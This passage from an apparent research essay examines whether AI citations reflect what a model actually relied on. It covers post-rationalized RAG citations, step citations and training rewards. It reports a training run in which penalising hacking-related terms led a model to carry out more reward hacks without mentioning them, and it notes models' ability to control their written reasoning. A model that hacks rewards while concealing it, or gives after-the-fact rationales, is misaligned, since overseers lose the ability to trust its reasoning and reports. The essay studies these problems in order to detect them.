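Citations to documents are the best studied. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents related to a question, and the model cites them in its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the document to write the statement. A model can instead answer from memory and attach a document that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

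The paper proposes a testable necessary condition for faithful citations: adding irrelevant documents to the context shouldn't change the citation if the answer stays the same. Failing this test is a good reason to doubt a citation, though passing doesn't prove that it is faithful. The paper's experiment found evidence of post-rationalization.

Training a model to give right answers doesn't seem to fix this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify, with the models they started from. Across four datasets, 11 of the 12 differences in post-rationalization were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exception was R-Search, which post-rationalized 3.0 points more than its starting model on one dataset. Some estimates had margins of five or six points either way,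 so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But there was little reason to expect one, because the reward didn't depend on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

Citations to earlier steps may be different, because Natural Program puts them before the working, which they can then influence. This order doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since the result can already be determined when the model starts the line. A premise-only checker can catch a missing citation, as it did in the rainfall problem, but it can't detect that the model didn't use a premise it correctly cited.

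### Training a model to write tidy links

Developers can reward a model for steps that follow from their cited premises, as Chen, Zhou and Zhang did with logic puzzles. But this reward doesn't depend on whether the cited premises caused the step. A model could reach an answer some other way and then write a derivation that earns the reward.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

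Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the same run. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the first run. That run was small and not part of any production model.

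The penalty here targeted a particular kind of behaviour, and the model didn't have to name premises. Rewarding citations gives a model no general reason to hide anything, and if a solver checks the steps, the written argument really does improve. The comparison applies only when the way the model actually reached its answer would score badly. If it guessed, remembered the answer or used a hint in the prompt, it has no acceptable premise to cite, so the reward would favour presenting a cleaner derivation instead. The links would then be more useful for checking the argument but less useful for finding out what the model did.

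Researchers could test whether this happens by changing the cited premises, both before and after such training, and measuring how often the steps change as a result. If more steps passed the solver after training but fewer changed with their premises, the links would have become less faithful to what the model relied on.

Some models may be able to control what they write in their traces without special training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores above all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. A model with that skill could probably add citations to its trace on request, but the citations would then be weaker evidence of what it relied on. A cautious developer could reward citations only in the final write-up, where a checker needs them, and apply no training pressure to the trace.
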